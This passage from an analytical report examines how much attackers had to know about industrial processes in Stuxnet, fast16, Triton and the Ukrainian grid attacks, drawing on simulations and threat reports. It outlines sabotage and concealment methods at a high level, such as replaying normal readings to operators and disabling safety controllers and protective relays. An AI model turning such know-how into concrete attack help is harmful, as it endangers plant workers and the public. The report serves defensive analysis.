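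Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues tried to plan attacks without knowledge of how the process behaves over time. They reviewed nine earlier papers on attacks of this kind and found that the attackers in them used multiple sources of information. Their own attacker had only an outline of the control loops, derived from a piping diagram, that didn't show whether a given sensor measured temperature or pressure. The attacker could falsify one sensor and had one attempt. They ran 748 simulations of the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant under two control schemes, covering about two and a half years of plant time. They counted a choice of sensor as near-optimal if it was among the three that forced a shutdown fastest.

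For the control scheme with 16 sensors, the outline pointed to one, which ranked in the top three for every kind of false reading tested. In one test, falsifying its readings shut the plant down in about 11 minutes, compared with an average of 2.7 hours for sensors picked at random, excluding the one that caused no shutdown. For the scheme with 10 sensors, the outline narrowed the choice to three. One or two of these were near-optimal, depending on the test, so an attacker choosing among them had a 33 or 67 per cent chance of picking well, compared with 30 per cent for a random guess among all 10.

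A little knowledge helped in these tests, but an attacker with none could also have got far. In the 11-minute test, 15 of the 16 sensors eventually caused a shutdown, so a random guess would have succeeded 94 per cent of the time. The outline mainly made the attack faster, which matters because operators have more chance to step in over 2.7 hours than over 11 minutes. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues assume that staff will notice the attack, so instead of hiding it they try to finish before staff can respond. Their result therefore does not contradict Green and colleagues' 2017 claim about hidden manipulation.

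The approach may not transfer well. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues highlight two patterns to look for in the outline because those had proved useful on these same two control schemes, so the results may make the method look better than it is. A third scheme or another plant would be a fairer test. The researchers also assume that the attacker can already falsify any sensor, which requires having solved the mapping problem. The attacker wanted only a shutdown, which the plant's own protections help to cause.

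The outline can be easy to produce. Researchers assembled one with 4,771 elements, without needing any drawings, by listening for seven weeks to the network that controls more than 20 buildings at the University of Twente. Building systems are a favourable case because their protocol describes control loops explicitly. An eavesdropper would learn much less in a factory whose devices exchange unlabelled numbers.

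### Are real attackers collecting this knowledge?

Dragos, a company that sells monitoring for industrial networks, reports that they are. Dragos (2026) describes three groups, under its own names for them, that went after different parts of process comprehension in 2025:

- **KAMACITE** scanned industrial devices in the United States from March to July. According to Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of the same research, it targeted operator screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways together, which suggests an interest in whole control loops.
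- **VOLTZITE** got into the computers that engineers use to program controllers, after gaining access to US pipeline operations. It took configuration files and alarm data, and investigated which conditions would make a process shut down.
- **AZURITE** took network diagrams, alarm data and process information from engineers' computers at manufacturers, energy companies and other organisations.

The VOLTZITE case is the strongest evidence, because the group went beyond listing equipment and investigated how the plant would react. In response, Dragos moved the group to Stage 2 of the industrial kill chain, which the company's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, had devised with Assante. But knowing what makes a process stop directly helps an attacker cause an outage. To damage equipment, an attacker would need to know much more about what happens if the process does not stop. KAMACITE's scanning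 is weaker evidence, because a scan can show that a motor drive exists without revealing what the motor turns.

Dragos has a commercial interest in making these threats look serious, and some of its wording goes further than its evidence. It describes the material AZURITE took as useful only for disrupting operations, but a rival manufacturer might also want process information. In September, Lee (2026) wrote in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that groups were learning how physical processes operate "well enough to disrupt them", and recommended the sort of monitoring Dragos sells. The company's public summaries don't show how well any of the groups understood what they had taken.

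Government evidence supports the more basic claim that intruders collect such material. The February 2024 advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, from CISA, NSA and the FBI, covers Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state-sponsored group that Dragos links to VOLTZITE. In one confirmed break-in, the group gathered diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear from a file server, and probably copied them out of the network. The agencies judge that the group mainly collects information that would help it take later actions with physical effects.

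Collecting plant data is an old practice, as the Havex spying tool showed. The 2022 advisory *TTPs of Indicted State Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors Targeting the Energy Sector*, from CISA, the FBI and the US Department of Energy, blamed Russia's security service, the FSB, for taking such data from energy companies from at least 2011 to 2018, and listed Havex among the names for the hackers responsible. Dragos presents the mapping of control loops as a fundamental shift. The new part may be that intruders look at the devices in a loop together and ask what would stop the process. Investigators can see which files an intruder copies, but they can rarely observe how the intruder combines and interprets them, because that happens on the intruder's own computers.

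## What did the makers of Stuxnet have to know?

Researchers have had copies of Stuxnet since 2010 and can infer from the code much of what its makers knew. The evidence is weaker on how the makers learned it and how much damage they did. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) is the most detailed reconstruction, and combines an analysis of the code with photographs and video from inside the Natanz plant.

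### Fragile machines in a tolerant plant

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas inside a tall rotor. The slightly heavier form of uranium drifts towards the wall, which leaves more of the useful lighter form near the middle. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many of them in a series of stages called a cascade. The machines in each stage share pipes, and each stage passes enriched gas to the stage after it and depleted gas to the stage before it. At the time, a cascade at Natanz had 164 machines in 15 stages.

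Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was an obsolete European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen, and Iran never got it to run reliably. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, who put the failure rate at up to 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a cascade would lose about 16 centrifuges a year, and the whole plant, which had 8,692 at its peak in November 2009, would lose more than two a day.

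Iran could cope with frequent centrifuge failures because it built the machines faster than they broke, and because a computer-controlled protection system kept the rest of the cascade running. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the shared pipes and staff replaced it. But cutting off several centrifuges in one stage raised the gas pressure in the others, which tolerate very little extra pressure. Iran therefore gave each stage another valve to let the excess gas out. Langner thinks Iran devised this addition itself, since Pakistan's centrifuges apparently never broke often enough to need it. The plant could keep running through single failures only as long as the protection system worked properly.

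### Two versions of Stuxnet

Analysts have found two quite different attacks on these rotors. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, dates the start of Stuxnet's development to as early as November 2005.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| In use | By November 2007 | From 2009; discovered in 2010 |
| System taken over | The protection system | The drives that spin the rotors |
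| Stress on the machines | Too much gas pressure | Abnormal speeds |
| What operators saw | A recording of normal readings | Readings left over from before the attack |
| How it spread | Infected project files for Siemens controllers | Also by itself, over trusted networks and USB sticks |

Langner judges the earlier attack to be about ten times as complex as the later one. Someone uploaded a copy of the earlier attack to a virus-scanning website in 2007, but no anti-virus company understood what it was. The later version used several previously unknown flaws in Windows and spread to roughly 100,000 computers, which made it much easier to notice. It also contained the earlier attack, switched off, so analysts found both.

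### What the code reveals about its makers

Both versions checked what equipment they had reached before interfering with the process. The earlier one targeted only Siemens controllers with a matching configuration, then waited for a particular combination of conditions in the process. The later one looked for enough frequency converters (devices that set a motor's speed) from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian.

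According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA did not know which converters Natanz used, because Iran had not declared their type or source. Iran also had not let inspectors see the control equipment in enough detail to identify the controllers. If Natanz was the target, then, the makers of Stuxnet had information that the inspectors lacked. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant had the converters Stuxnet looked for. The later version of Stuxnet also contained a normal running speed within about 0.1 per cent of the figure officials gave for the IR-1. That is good evidence that the makers had this machine in mind, but not that they had watched it run. One of those officials said Iran kept the actual speed lower to reduce breakages, so the makers could have taken the figure from the design.

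The earlier version is much better evidence that Stuxnet's makers knew this particular plant. To attack the protection system, they had to understand an arrangement that, if Langner is right, was missing from the Khan designs. They could not have relied on the press photographs of Natanz's control screens that Langner used, because Iran released those in 2008 and the malware was in circulation by November 2007. Langner speculates that Iran worked out its pressure control between 2003 and 2006, in which case the makers must have learned of it soon afterwards. He suggests that whoever supplied the details knew the project closely.

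Knowledge this specific goes out of date when the plant changes. Iran later changed the number of machines and stages in a cascade, and Langner notes that either change would have made the earlier attack useless. An attacker who wants such a weapon to keep working therefore has to keep collecting intelligence on the plant.

The methods of concealment also show some understanding of what operators expected to see. The earlier version sent recorded readings to the control room and to the plant's own control program, so nothing in the readings would have alerted the staff or triggered the software alarms. Langner published this finding in November 2010, and Langner (2011) reports that Symantec then verified it. The later version suspended the normal control program instead of replaying readings, so any display that relied on the controller would have kept showing the last speeds it had received.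 Rotors normally spin at a constant speed, so a frozen speed reading looked normal, though a frozen pressure reading might have looked odd. The choice of method was partly forced, since Langner adds that replaying recordings would not have worked on the smaller controller.

Neither method hid the attack completely. Langner thinks that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the rotors change speed if they had taken off their ear protection, and that an experienced control engineer would eventually have found the suspended program. The makers seem to have accepted that risk in the later version.

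The makers seem to have wanted the centrifuges to wear out early instead of all breaking at once. The earlier version closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, which Langner takes as a sign that it was meant to stop before it caused a catastrophe. Letting the pressure keep rising could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Mass destruction would also have done limited harm to the program because Iran had spares. In the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock.

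Sabotage is easier to hide in a plant whose machines often break. Suppose the machines in a cascade fail independently, at an average of 16 a year. Chance alone will then produce 20 or more failures in about one year in five, so the operators could not infer sabotage from a few extra failures. To exploit this, an attacker has to know how often the machines normally fail, which is not in the plant's drawings.

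Other analysts are less sure about the restraint. McDonald and colleagues write that the earlier version would have seriously damaged the enrichment system as a whole. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) is closer to Langner's view and says the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. It adds that the attack covered only six of the 18 cascades in a module, for reasons nobody has explained.

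The later version raises the same difficulty because it did not interfere with the protection system. Langner thinks this was deliberate, since the makers already had code that could have disabled it. Albright and colleagues see a possible weakness, because independent safety systems may have activated and saved some of the centrifuges. The code is consistent with both readings.

### Did the makers practise on real centrifuges?

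Langner argues that the makers of Stuxnet must have tested it on a working copy of an IR-1 centrifuge cascade, running on real uranium hexafluoride. The attack was too complex to work without thorough testing, and changes in pressure or speed affect a centrifuge full of gas quite differently from an empty one. Few organisations could build such a cascade, so the knowledge gained from it would be the most expensive in the operation.

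Langner infers from the code that the makers had a whole cascade to practise on, and the only direct support comes from the press. *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran*, a 2026 article on the computer security site Zero Day, reports that a test in the United States in early 2006 showed that the sabotage could work, and that President George W. Bush approved the operation after seeing the results. A successful test fits Langner's argument, but it doesn't establish that the makers had a whole cascade. They may also have learned from Natanz itself. Langner calls the campaign a field experiment, and the change of method in 2009 suggests that the makers were still finding out what worked.

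Many other common claims about Stuxnet also come from reporting, not from the code. The *New York Times* reporter David Sanger relied on unnamed officials when he attributed it to the United States and Israel, and Zero Day reports that a Dutch mole installed the malware at Natanz in 2007. If there was a mole, the makers had a human source as well as stolen files. Langner argues from the technical evidence that network traffic and computer configurations from Natanz could not have supplied all the knowledge in the attacks, which is compatible with a human source. He suspects that the operation drew on specialists who had already spent years sabotaging equipment on its way to Iran.

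### How many centrifuges broke?

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues derived this figure from IAEA inspection reports, which indicate that Iran replaced roughly that many in late 2009 or early 2010. Some would have broken anyway. At the highest ordinary failure rate, the plant would lose about 220 in three months, so if all 1,000 failed within one such period, ordinary failures would not account for roughly 780 of them.

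Stuxnet is the most likely cause of the centrifuge losses at Natanz, but nobody has proved it. The losses were concentrated in one module, where they affected at least 11 of the 18 cascades. Albright and colleagues considered whether that module had simply received badly made centrifuges, but found it hard to see why such machines would have run for months before failing. Langner notes, however, that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's troubles could in theory have had a different cause. Iran's President Ahmadinejad said that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of the country's atomic energy organisation said that staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

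The effect on Iran's nuclear programme is even less certain. Its output of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing, though it stayed well below what the machines should have produced. flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, a blog post, quotes a 2011 update from the Institute for Science and International Security, which found that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion but not the build-up of enriched uranium. The institute added that centrifuges may be harder to destroy by cyberattack than people often believe. Langner nevertheless estimates that the attack set the programme back two years. Both views can be right if the attack delayed the programme's growth but not its production at the time.

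The breakages are linked to the later, simpler attack because they came after the makers had switched to it. That attack took less understanding of the plant than the earlier one, and nobody knows whether the earlier one achieved anything. The makers still had to know which devices drove the rotors and which speeds were dangerous, but the timing suggests that they didn't need all the knowledge in the earlier version to break machines.

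### Does Stuxnet show that such attacks are always expensive?

*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) argues that turning access into a weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally think. Cyberattacks therefore add a little to the power of countries that are already strong. Social and technical uncertainty limits them further, because an attacker cannot be confident of what an operation will do. Lindsay argues that Stuxnet supports the opposite of the popular view that cyberattacks help weak states against strong ones, favour the attacker and undermine deterrence.

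Stuxnet's history supports the point about uncertainty. Its makers had exceptional intelligence and probably a test site, yet they changed their method partway through, and breaking centrifuges had no visible effect on output.

Langner accepts that Stuxnet took the resources of a state, mainly for intelligence, infiltration and testing, but denies that similar attacks on other targets would. He argues that others can copy the techniques. Stuxnet took over its controllers by using their ordinary features, and makers of industrial equipment cannot remove a feature as quickly as they can fix a bug. He also argues that a less ambitious attacker could give up some sophistication and reliability and hit a larger number of ordinary targets.

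Copying Stuxnet would help an attacker less than Langner suggests. The copier learns how to take over a certain kind of controller and feed it false readings. That is useful at any plant with such controllers, but it doesn't tell the attacker which valve matters in a paper mill or how long a pump there will survive misuse. Langner argues that plants of the same type often share physical weaknesses, and that engineers' safety studies describe these weaknesses. Such studies would help with the damage stage, which Krotofil and colleagues consider the one hackers know least about. But each study covers one site, so the attacker would still have to steal and understand the one for the target.

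The second part is stronger, because much of what the makers of Stuxnet had to know followed from their goal. They wanted to damage one secret plant over months or years without anyone realising, so they needed the false readings, the limits on the damage and some idea of the normal failure rate. An attacker content with one obvious breakdown could do without most of this, and one with many targets could also skip much of the testing, since most attempts could fail. Either attacker would still have to find something that breaks before the plant's protections act. At Natanz that would have meant learning about the protection system or, as in the later version, finding a way to stress the rotors without interfering with that system.

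Natanz was harder to attack than most plants in some ways and easier in others. It was secret and had no internet connection, which made information and access unusually hard to get. But its centrifuges were exceptionally fragile, while most industrial equipment has a wider safety margin. Langner notes that specialists had long known about the weakness of centrifuge rotors, so Stuxnet's makers did not have to discover it. An attacker targeting another plant might find its documents more easily but have more trouble damaging its equipment.

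Stuxnet is therefore good evidence for the 2017 claim by Green and colleagues that an attacker needs deep knowledge of a process to manipulate it in a chosen way without being noticed. It is much weaker evidence about the knowledge needed for crude damage, which Stuxnet's makers could probably have caused but apparently did not want.

### fast16, an older sabotage program

Stuxnet had no close public parallel from its own period until April 2026, when SentinelOne's *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* described fast16, a program built in 2005 that secretly changed the results of engineering calculations. The name fast16 appears in files that hackers stole from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and leaked in 2017, in a list of programs that the agency's operators were to leave alone if they found them on a computer. The "5 years"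 in the title is counted from Stuxnet's discovery, but Stuxnet was already being developed in 2005, according to Zero Day, so the two programs are contemporaries.

SentinelOne could not tell exactly which calculations fast16 was meant to corrupt. In May, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, commercial programs that simulate crashes, explosions and the behaviour of materials under stress. fast16 interfered only when an engineer was simulating high explosives compressing a uranium core, as in a nuclear weapon. It then lowered the reported pressure, so a design that might have worked appeared to fail. Other simulations, such as car crashes, ran normally.

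The makers of fast16 had to know which equations describe high explosives, how each program stored its results, and at what point in the simulation a false number would mislead. They also kept up with their victims' software, since the code contains changes for up to ten versions of it. Symantec noticed that support for one older version seemed to have been added after support for a newer one. Perhaps the engineers had gone back to the old version to avoid the strange results, and the attackers had then added support for it. fast16 also spread to other computers on the same network, so repeating a calculation on another machine there would give the same wrong answer.

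This is as much specialist knowledge as Stuxnet contained, but testing the attack would have been far cheaper, because anyone with a copy of LS-DYNA can run a simulation and see how a change affects the result without building a centrifuge cascade. The attackers also didn't have to deal with control loops, trips or relief valves.

For the same reason, fast16 is not a case of physical damage. Symantec does not know how the engineers reacted, and thinks an expert might have noticed inconsistencies in the results. David Albright, a physicist who analyzed the Natanz losses, told Zero Day that the false figures would have wasted time and lowered morale, but he very much doubted that they had caused a real accident. He considers Iran the likely target but cannot rule out North Korea or Syria. If the United States or an ally built fast16, as the leaked file suggests, it adds little evidence about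 who can acquire such knowledge, because the same few governments may have been behind both fast16 and Stuxnet.

Identifying fast16's purpose also required more than skill with code. According to Zero Day, SentinelOne's researchers failed for years to decipher the program before making progress with the help of AI. They linked it to high-precision calculations and identified three possible target programs. Symantec worked out the rest with advice from Albright's institute, which specialises in nuclear weapons.

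## What went wrong for the attackers in Triton and the 2016 Ukrainian grid attack?

Stuxnet probably broke some of the machines it targeted. Two later attacks, on Ukraine's power grid in December 2016 and on a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 (Triton), caused nothing worse than outages, although many analysts think the attackers wanted lasting damage. In both cases, the attackers tampered, or tried to tamper, with equipment that protects the physical process. If they failed because they didn't understand what they were attacking, these are the best real examples of process comprehension as a barrier. The Saudi attack has the fuller public record.

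### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh is a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea, set up as a joint venture between Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical. Its safety instrumented system used Triconex controllers from the French company Schneider Electric. These act automatically, like household circuit breakers, once enough of them detect a problem. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the break-in, told a conference that the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide gas or an explosion, according to E&E News. E&E News based its account on interviews and unpublished documents.

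According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017 and had reached an engineer's computer in the control network by about 29 May. On 2 June they accidentally tripped a safety controller, and the refinery stopped for a week. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and then in their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. The engineers attributed the trip to a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network.

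At 7:43 pm on 4 August, six controllers shut the process down. Control room staff saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. This time the engineers searched more widely and found unusual traffic between the office network and the control network, which should have been separate. A Saudi Aramco team that included Gutmanis then discovered the malware, later named Triton after the Triconex controllers (Dragos calls it TRISIS). In mid-August the intruders realised that someone had spotted them and deleted what traces they could. FireEye, the security company that took over the investigation, published its first account in December without naming the plant.

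The August shutdown lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks low for a complete shutdown. The company sells more than $9 billion of products a year, so ten days without sales would cost it about $250 million. E&E News reports that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain some of the difference.

It is less clear how long the intruders had to study the plant. The earliest specific traces that Idaho National Laboratory lists date from around 23 May, ten days before the first trip, but the intruders may have arrived well before that. Computer Weekly quotes FireEye researchers as saying that the group spent almost a year inside a network before it reached the safety system's engineering computer. That network belonged to a second victim, which CERT-EU's *New TRITON attack* (2019) covers. The 12 months that Krotofil gives for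 Triton may describe the same intrusion. Ten days would be very little time to learn how a refinery works, but a year might be enough.

### The Moscow institute

Iran was an early suspect because a hacking group with links to its government had also probed Petro Rabigh's networks. But FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) traced the intrusion with high confidence to the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a state-owned laboratory in Moscow. The intruders had used an internet address registered to the institute and kept Moscow working hours. FireEye had no specific evidence that the institute wrote the Triton malware, but inferred that it probably had the expertise, partly because some of its divisions work on protecting critical infrastructure and on industrial safety in emergencies. The hackers may therefore have had safety engineers as colleagues, though nobody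 has shown that they consulted any.

The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the institute in 2020 for its part in building Triton, as E&E News reported. In March 2022 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that Gladkikh and others designed Triton to stop the refinery's safety systems from working while everything appeared normal, which would have let them damage the plant and injure people nearby. Instead, a fault in the malware's operation allegedly caused the two emergency shutdowns. In 2018 the group allegedly researched similar refineries in the United States and tried, without success, to break into their owner's computers. The indictment does not name the Saudi plant, but Hart Energy notes that the British government placed the refinery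 in Saudi Arabia. These are only allegations, and they concern what the attackers could have done with Triton more than what they had decided to do.

### What was Triton for?

Most analysts think the intruders were preparing to cause physical damage. FireEye reached that view with "moderate confidence" in a December 2017 assessment quoted by Security Affairs, and considered the shutdown inadvertent. Joe Slowik, who studied the attack at Dragos, agrees. He says the attackers had to disable the safety system and also make the process dangerous through the ordinary control system, because disabling a safety system harms nobody while the process stays within its limits. In ICS Village's *Mission Kill*, a recorded conference talk, Slowik reports hearing from people who worked on the incident that the intruders had broken into both systems.

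To do this, the attackers would have had to understand the process well enough to know which conditions endanger that refinery, how to bring them about without the operators correcting them, and what the mechanical safeguards would do. FireEye pointed out that these safeguards limit the damage anyone can do through a safety controller, according to SecurityWeek's *New “Triton” ICS Malware Used in Critical Infrastructure Attack*. The public accounts describe only the tool for taking over the safety controllers and include no plan for making the process itself dangerous, so they give no basis for judging how well the attackers understood the refinery.

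The attackers may not have needed such a plan yet. FireEye also suggested that the intrusion could be preparation for a contingency, and E&E News's sources thought the intruders meant to keep hidden access to the controllers until the right moment. In that case, they could have left most of the engineering for later.

Some observers have suggested that the attack on Petro Rabigh was a test. Relations between Russia and Saudi Arabia were improving in 2017, so a deliberate attempt to blow up a Saudi refinery would be hard to explain. Russian hackers may have wanted to practice on a live plant before moving to the targets they cared about. Their alleged interest in American refineries a few months later fits this explanation. Testing whether the malware could take over a safety controller would require detailed knowledge of the controller but almost no knowledge of the plant's chemistry.

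It is also possible that the attackers only wanted a shutdown, though this fits their behaviour badly. The CyberWire (2019), reporting on another of Slowik's talks, lists shutdown among the uses of a hijacked safety controller, which could treat safe conditions as unsafe. This would take very little understanding of the process, because the plant's own protections would shut it down. However, the attackers had already stopped the plant in June, and they still kept working quietly for two months and fought to keep their access after they were discovered in August. Triton was also built for lasting, hidden control of the safety system, which is far more than a shutdown requires. Slowik considers destruction the most likely aim.

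### Did chemistry or code defeat them?

The immediate cause of the August shutdown was a software fault. Each safety controller has redundant processors that check one another's programs, and according to Idaho National Laboratory, investigators found that the programs had failed this check. The controllers then moved the plant to a safe state, as designed. Temperatures and pressures in the refinery were normal. Schneider said its system had "responded appropriately", which is fair, but the check caught a mistake in the malware and might not have caught a better version.

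The attackers knew a great deal about the controllers. Schneider's protocol for communicating with them has no public documentation, so the attackers apparently had to work it out for themselves. Triton also matched the exact model and software version at Petro Rabigh. But the attackers seem not to have tested it enough on equipment set up like the plant's. FireEye found that someone had repeatedly tested whether the group's intrusion tools could get past antivirus software, in one case improving a tool between two attempts to use it on a victim's computers. Those tests belong to the first stage of the industrial kill chain. There is no similar public evidence of the second-stage testing that Assante and Lee describe.

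The attackers should have realized from the June trip that something was wrong with their method. They had two months to find the problem, but then caused a larger trip. Perhaps they never learned why the plant had stopped, or perhaps they fixed one fault and ran into another.

Plant Engineering's *The most infamous cyber-attacks on industrial systems*, which summarises a paper by Slowik, attributes the failures of Triton and the 2016 grid attack mainly to the attackers' immature understanding of industrial control environments. Whether this contradicts the software explanation depends on what "understanding" covers. Green and colleagues define process comprehension to include the computational parts of a plant, so not knowing how a safety controller will react to a changed program counts as a gap in it. Many people have a narrower definition in mind, knowledge of the chemistry and machinery,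 and Triton provides almost no evidence about that because the attackers never got far enough to need it.

The difference matters when assessing an AI model, because a model could have helped the Triton group write and test more reliable controller code, removing the known fault, without teaching them anything about refining oil.

### A short blackout in Kyiv

On 17 December 2016, malware known as Industroyer or CRASHOVERRIDE opened circuit breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024), a fifth of the city's people lost power in the first known blackout caused by malware designed to attack a grid autonomously. Power came back in just over an hour.

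*CRASHOVERRIDE*, Dragos' first report on the 2016 attack, treated the malware as a tool for causing outages. Dragos expected that attackers could use it to cut power for hours or perhaps a few days, but not weeks, and noted that they had not shown knowledge of any industrial process outside the grid.

Slowik later reexamined the evidence and concluded that the outage was meant to be only the first stage of the attack. The malware included a component that targeted protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current becomes abnormal so that a fault doesn't spread to expensive equipment. The attackers tried to disable relays after cutting the power. This would have had no immediate effect, because a line with no current doesn't need protection, so Slowik infers that they were planning for when the power returned. They had reason to expect that to happen quickly, because Ukrainian crews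 had restored power by hand after an attack in 2015. Dragos estimated that if unprotected equipment had then failed, repairs could have extended the outage to months or longer.

The relays kept working because the component contained coding errors, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. The attackers also reached fewer of the grid's control systems than they intended, which helps explain why the blackout was so short. Dragos concludes that "the attack as implemented failed".

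Nobody knows whether the attack would have succeeded with correct code. Dragos itself cautions that a transmission grid has many other safeguards that might have prevented damage even with the relays disabled. Because the code was faulty, the attack didn't really test how well the attackers understood the grid.

If Slowik is right about the aim, the attackers had thought about some of the subtler parts of process comprehension. They knew what the relays were for and had considered how repair crews would behave, which is hard to learn from stolen files. They then failed at programming, which hackers might have been expected to do well. The 2016 attack therefore fits poorly with the view that hacking skill is plentiful and engineering knowledge is what attackers lack. Cary and Cebul could still be right that the malware's makers relied partly on guesswork, since attackers can know why relays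 matter while guessing which breakers they have reached.

But Slowik is inferring a plan from a component that did not work. The attackers may have had no such plan and just disabled everything they could. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) mentions the attack on the relay, along with wiped computers and disabled backup power supplies, as examples of the separate disruptive acts in the 2015 and 2016 attacks. It doesn't single out the relay attack as the main purpose. Slowik's account explains the timing better, but it depends on the attackers having planned ahead in a way that nobody observed.

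### Simpler attacks on the same grid

Ukraine's grid also suffered attacks that relied much less on special malware. On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three power distribution companies and used their ordinary functions to open breakers manually. The Record's *Life during wartime* reports that at least 200,000 people lost power and that the United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers. In April 2022, someone tried to cause another blackout with Industroyer2, a new version of the 2016 malware, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). In October 2022, Sandworm, a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence, again caused an outage using functions the control system already had, at the same time as missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure.

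| Attack | Means of cutting the power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Intruders operating the control systems by hand | At least 200,000 people without power, some for up to six hours |
| December 2016 | Purpose-built malware | A fifth of Kyiv without power for just over an hour |
| April 2022 | A simplified version of that malware | An attempted blackout |
| October 2022 | Commands through the control system's own software | An unplanned outage during missile strikes |

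The 2016 attack was the most ambitious of the four, but its blackout was shorter than that of 2015. The 2015 and October 2022 attackers wanted an outage and could cause one by using the grid's controls much as an operator would. They had to know which commands would disconnect customers, but not how to destroy a transformer. The control system is built to make the effects of those commands clear to its users.

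Proska and colleagues estimate that Sandworm may have developed the industrial part of the October 2022 attack in as little as two months. They think the group saved time and effort by using existing functions, and that it could quickly prepare similar attacks on other makers' control systems. This is some evidence that outages are getting easier for an experienced group to cause. It does not show that damaging equipment is getting easier, because the group saved time by leaving out the components that had made earlier attacks more complicated.

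### Slowik's argument about process integrity

Slowik thinks Stuxnet, CRASHOVERRIDE and TRISIS were all attempts to undermine process integrity, which is operators' ability to control a process, including by stopping it when safety requires, and to trust what they know about its condition. People usually picture an industrial attack as one that immediately causes a blackout or an explosion, so defenders concentrate on keeping the process available. Slowik argues that they need to protect its integrity too.

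In each case, the attackers meant the direct interference to make greater harm possible. The makers of Stuxnet wore out centrifuges while hiding the reason, so that Iranian engineers would lose confidence in their equipment and suppliers. The 2016 attackers, on Slowik's account, wanted crews to restore power without knowing that the grid had lost its protection. The Triton group wanted a safety system that looked healthy but would not act. Dragos adds, in its summary of Slowik's paper, that such a change can also do harm later, when staff restart a process without knowing that someone has altered it. The June 2017 restart at Petro Rabigh carried this risk because staff had looked for a broken part but not for an intruder.

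Attacking integrity takes more process comprehension than causing an outage. Slowik thinks attackers are acquiring this knowledge, and illustrates the point with an attack that involved no hacking. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit Abqaiq, the Saudi plant that processes most of the country's crude oil. They mainly struck the equipment that removes sulphur, without which the oil is much harder to sell, and largely spared the storage tanks. The attackers evidently knew which part of the process mattered most, and that made a limited strike far more disruptive.

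The argument is most convincing for Stuxnet, where the code for hiding the damage worked and analysts could study it. For the other two attacks, it depends on what the attackers meant to do next. The CyberWire reports that Slowik himself thinks Stuxnet basically worked, CRASHOVERRIDE largely failed and TRISIS failed. So of the three, only Stuxnet shows that an integrity attack can succeed, and its makers had the resources of a state and probably a site to practise on.

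The later history of Ukraine's grid is also hard to reconcile with a steady move towards attacks on integrity. Proska and colleagues found that suspected Russian military attacks on industrial systems became narrower between 2015 and 2022, with fewer disruptive components in each, which they attribute partly to the faster pace of wartime operations. A group that, if Slowik is right, tried to cause lasting damage in 2016 had settled for outages by 2022. It may have decided that lasting damage was not worth the effort, particularly when missiles could destroy the same equipment.

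### What a failed attack can reveal

The failures of Triton and the 2016 attack do not prove that process comprehension is the bottleneck. Skilled, well-funded attackers got in, tried to cause damage and could not, which shows only that the attempts were hard. Suppose an attack needs both adequate knowledge of the process and software that works. To use invented numbers, one group has a 20 per cent chance of adequate knowledge and a 90 per cent chance of working software. For another group, the chances are reversed. Both groups succeed 18 per cent of the time, so learning only that an attack failed gives no more reason than before to think that knowledge was the bottleneck.

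In both Triton and the 2016 Ukrainian grid attack, the known faults were in the attackers' software. This counts somewhat against the view that the attackers lacked knowledge of the physical process, but it doesn't show that they had it, because both attempts stopped before that knowledge could make a difference. FireEye's researchers told Computer Weekly that industrial attacks usually take years because attackers need time to learn the target's processes and build custom tools. They did not say how much time each takes, and the public record of these two attacks doesn't include it.

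The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Investigators found Triton because it tripped the plant twice. If the malware had worked properly, it might have sat unnoticed in the safety controllers for years, so known cases probably overrepresent attackers who made mistakes. A group that studied a refinery but gave up because it did not understand the process would leave little trace. Such groups would be the best evidence that lack of process knowledge holds attackers back, but there is no way to count them.

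## Has physical harm been caused with little knowledge of the process?

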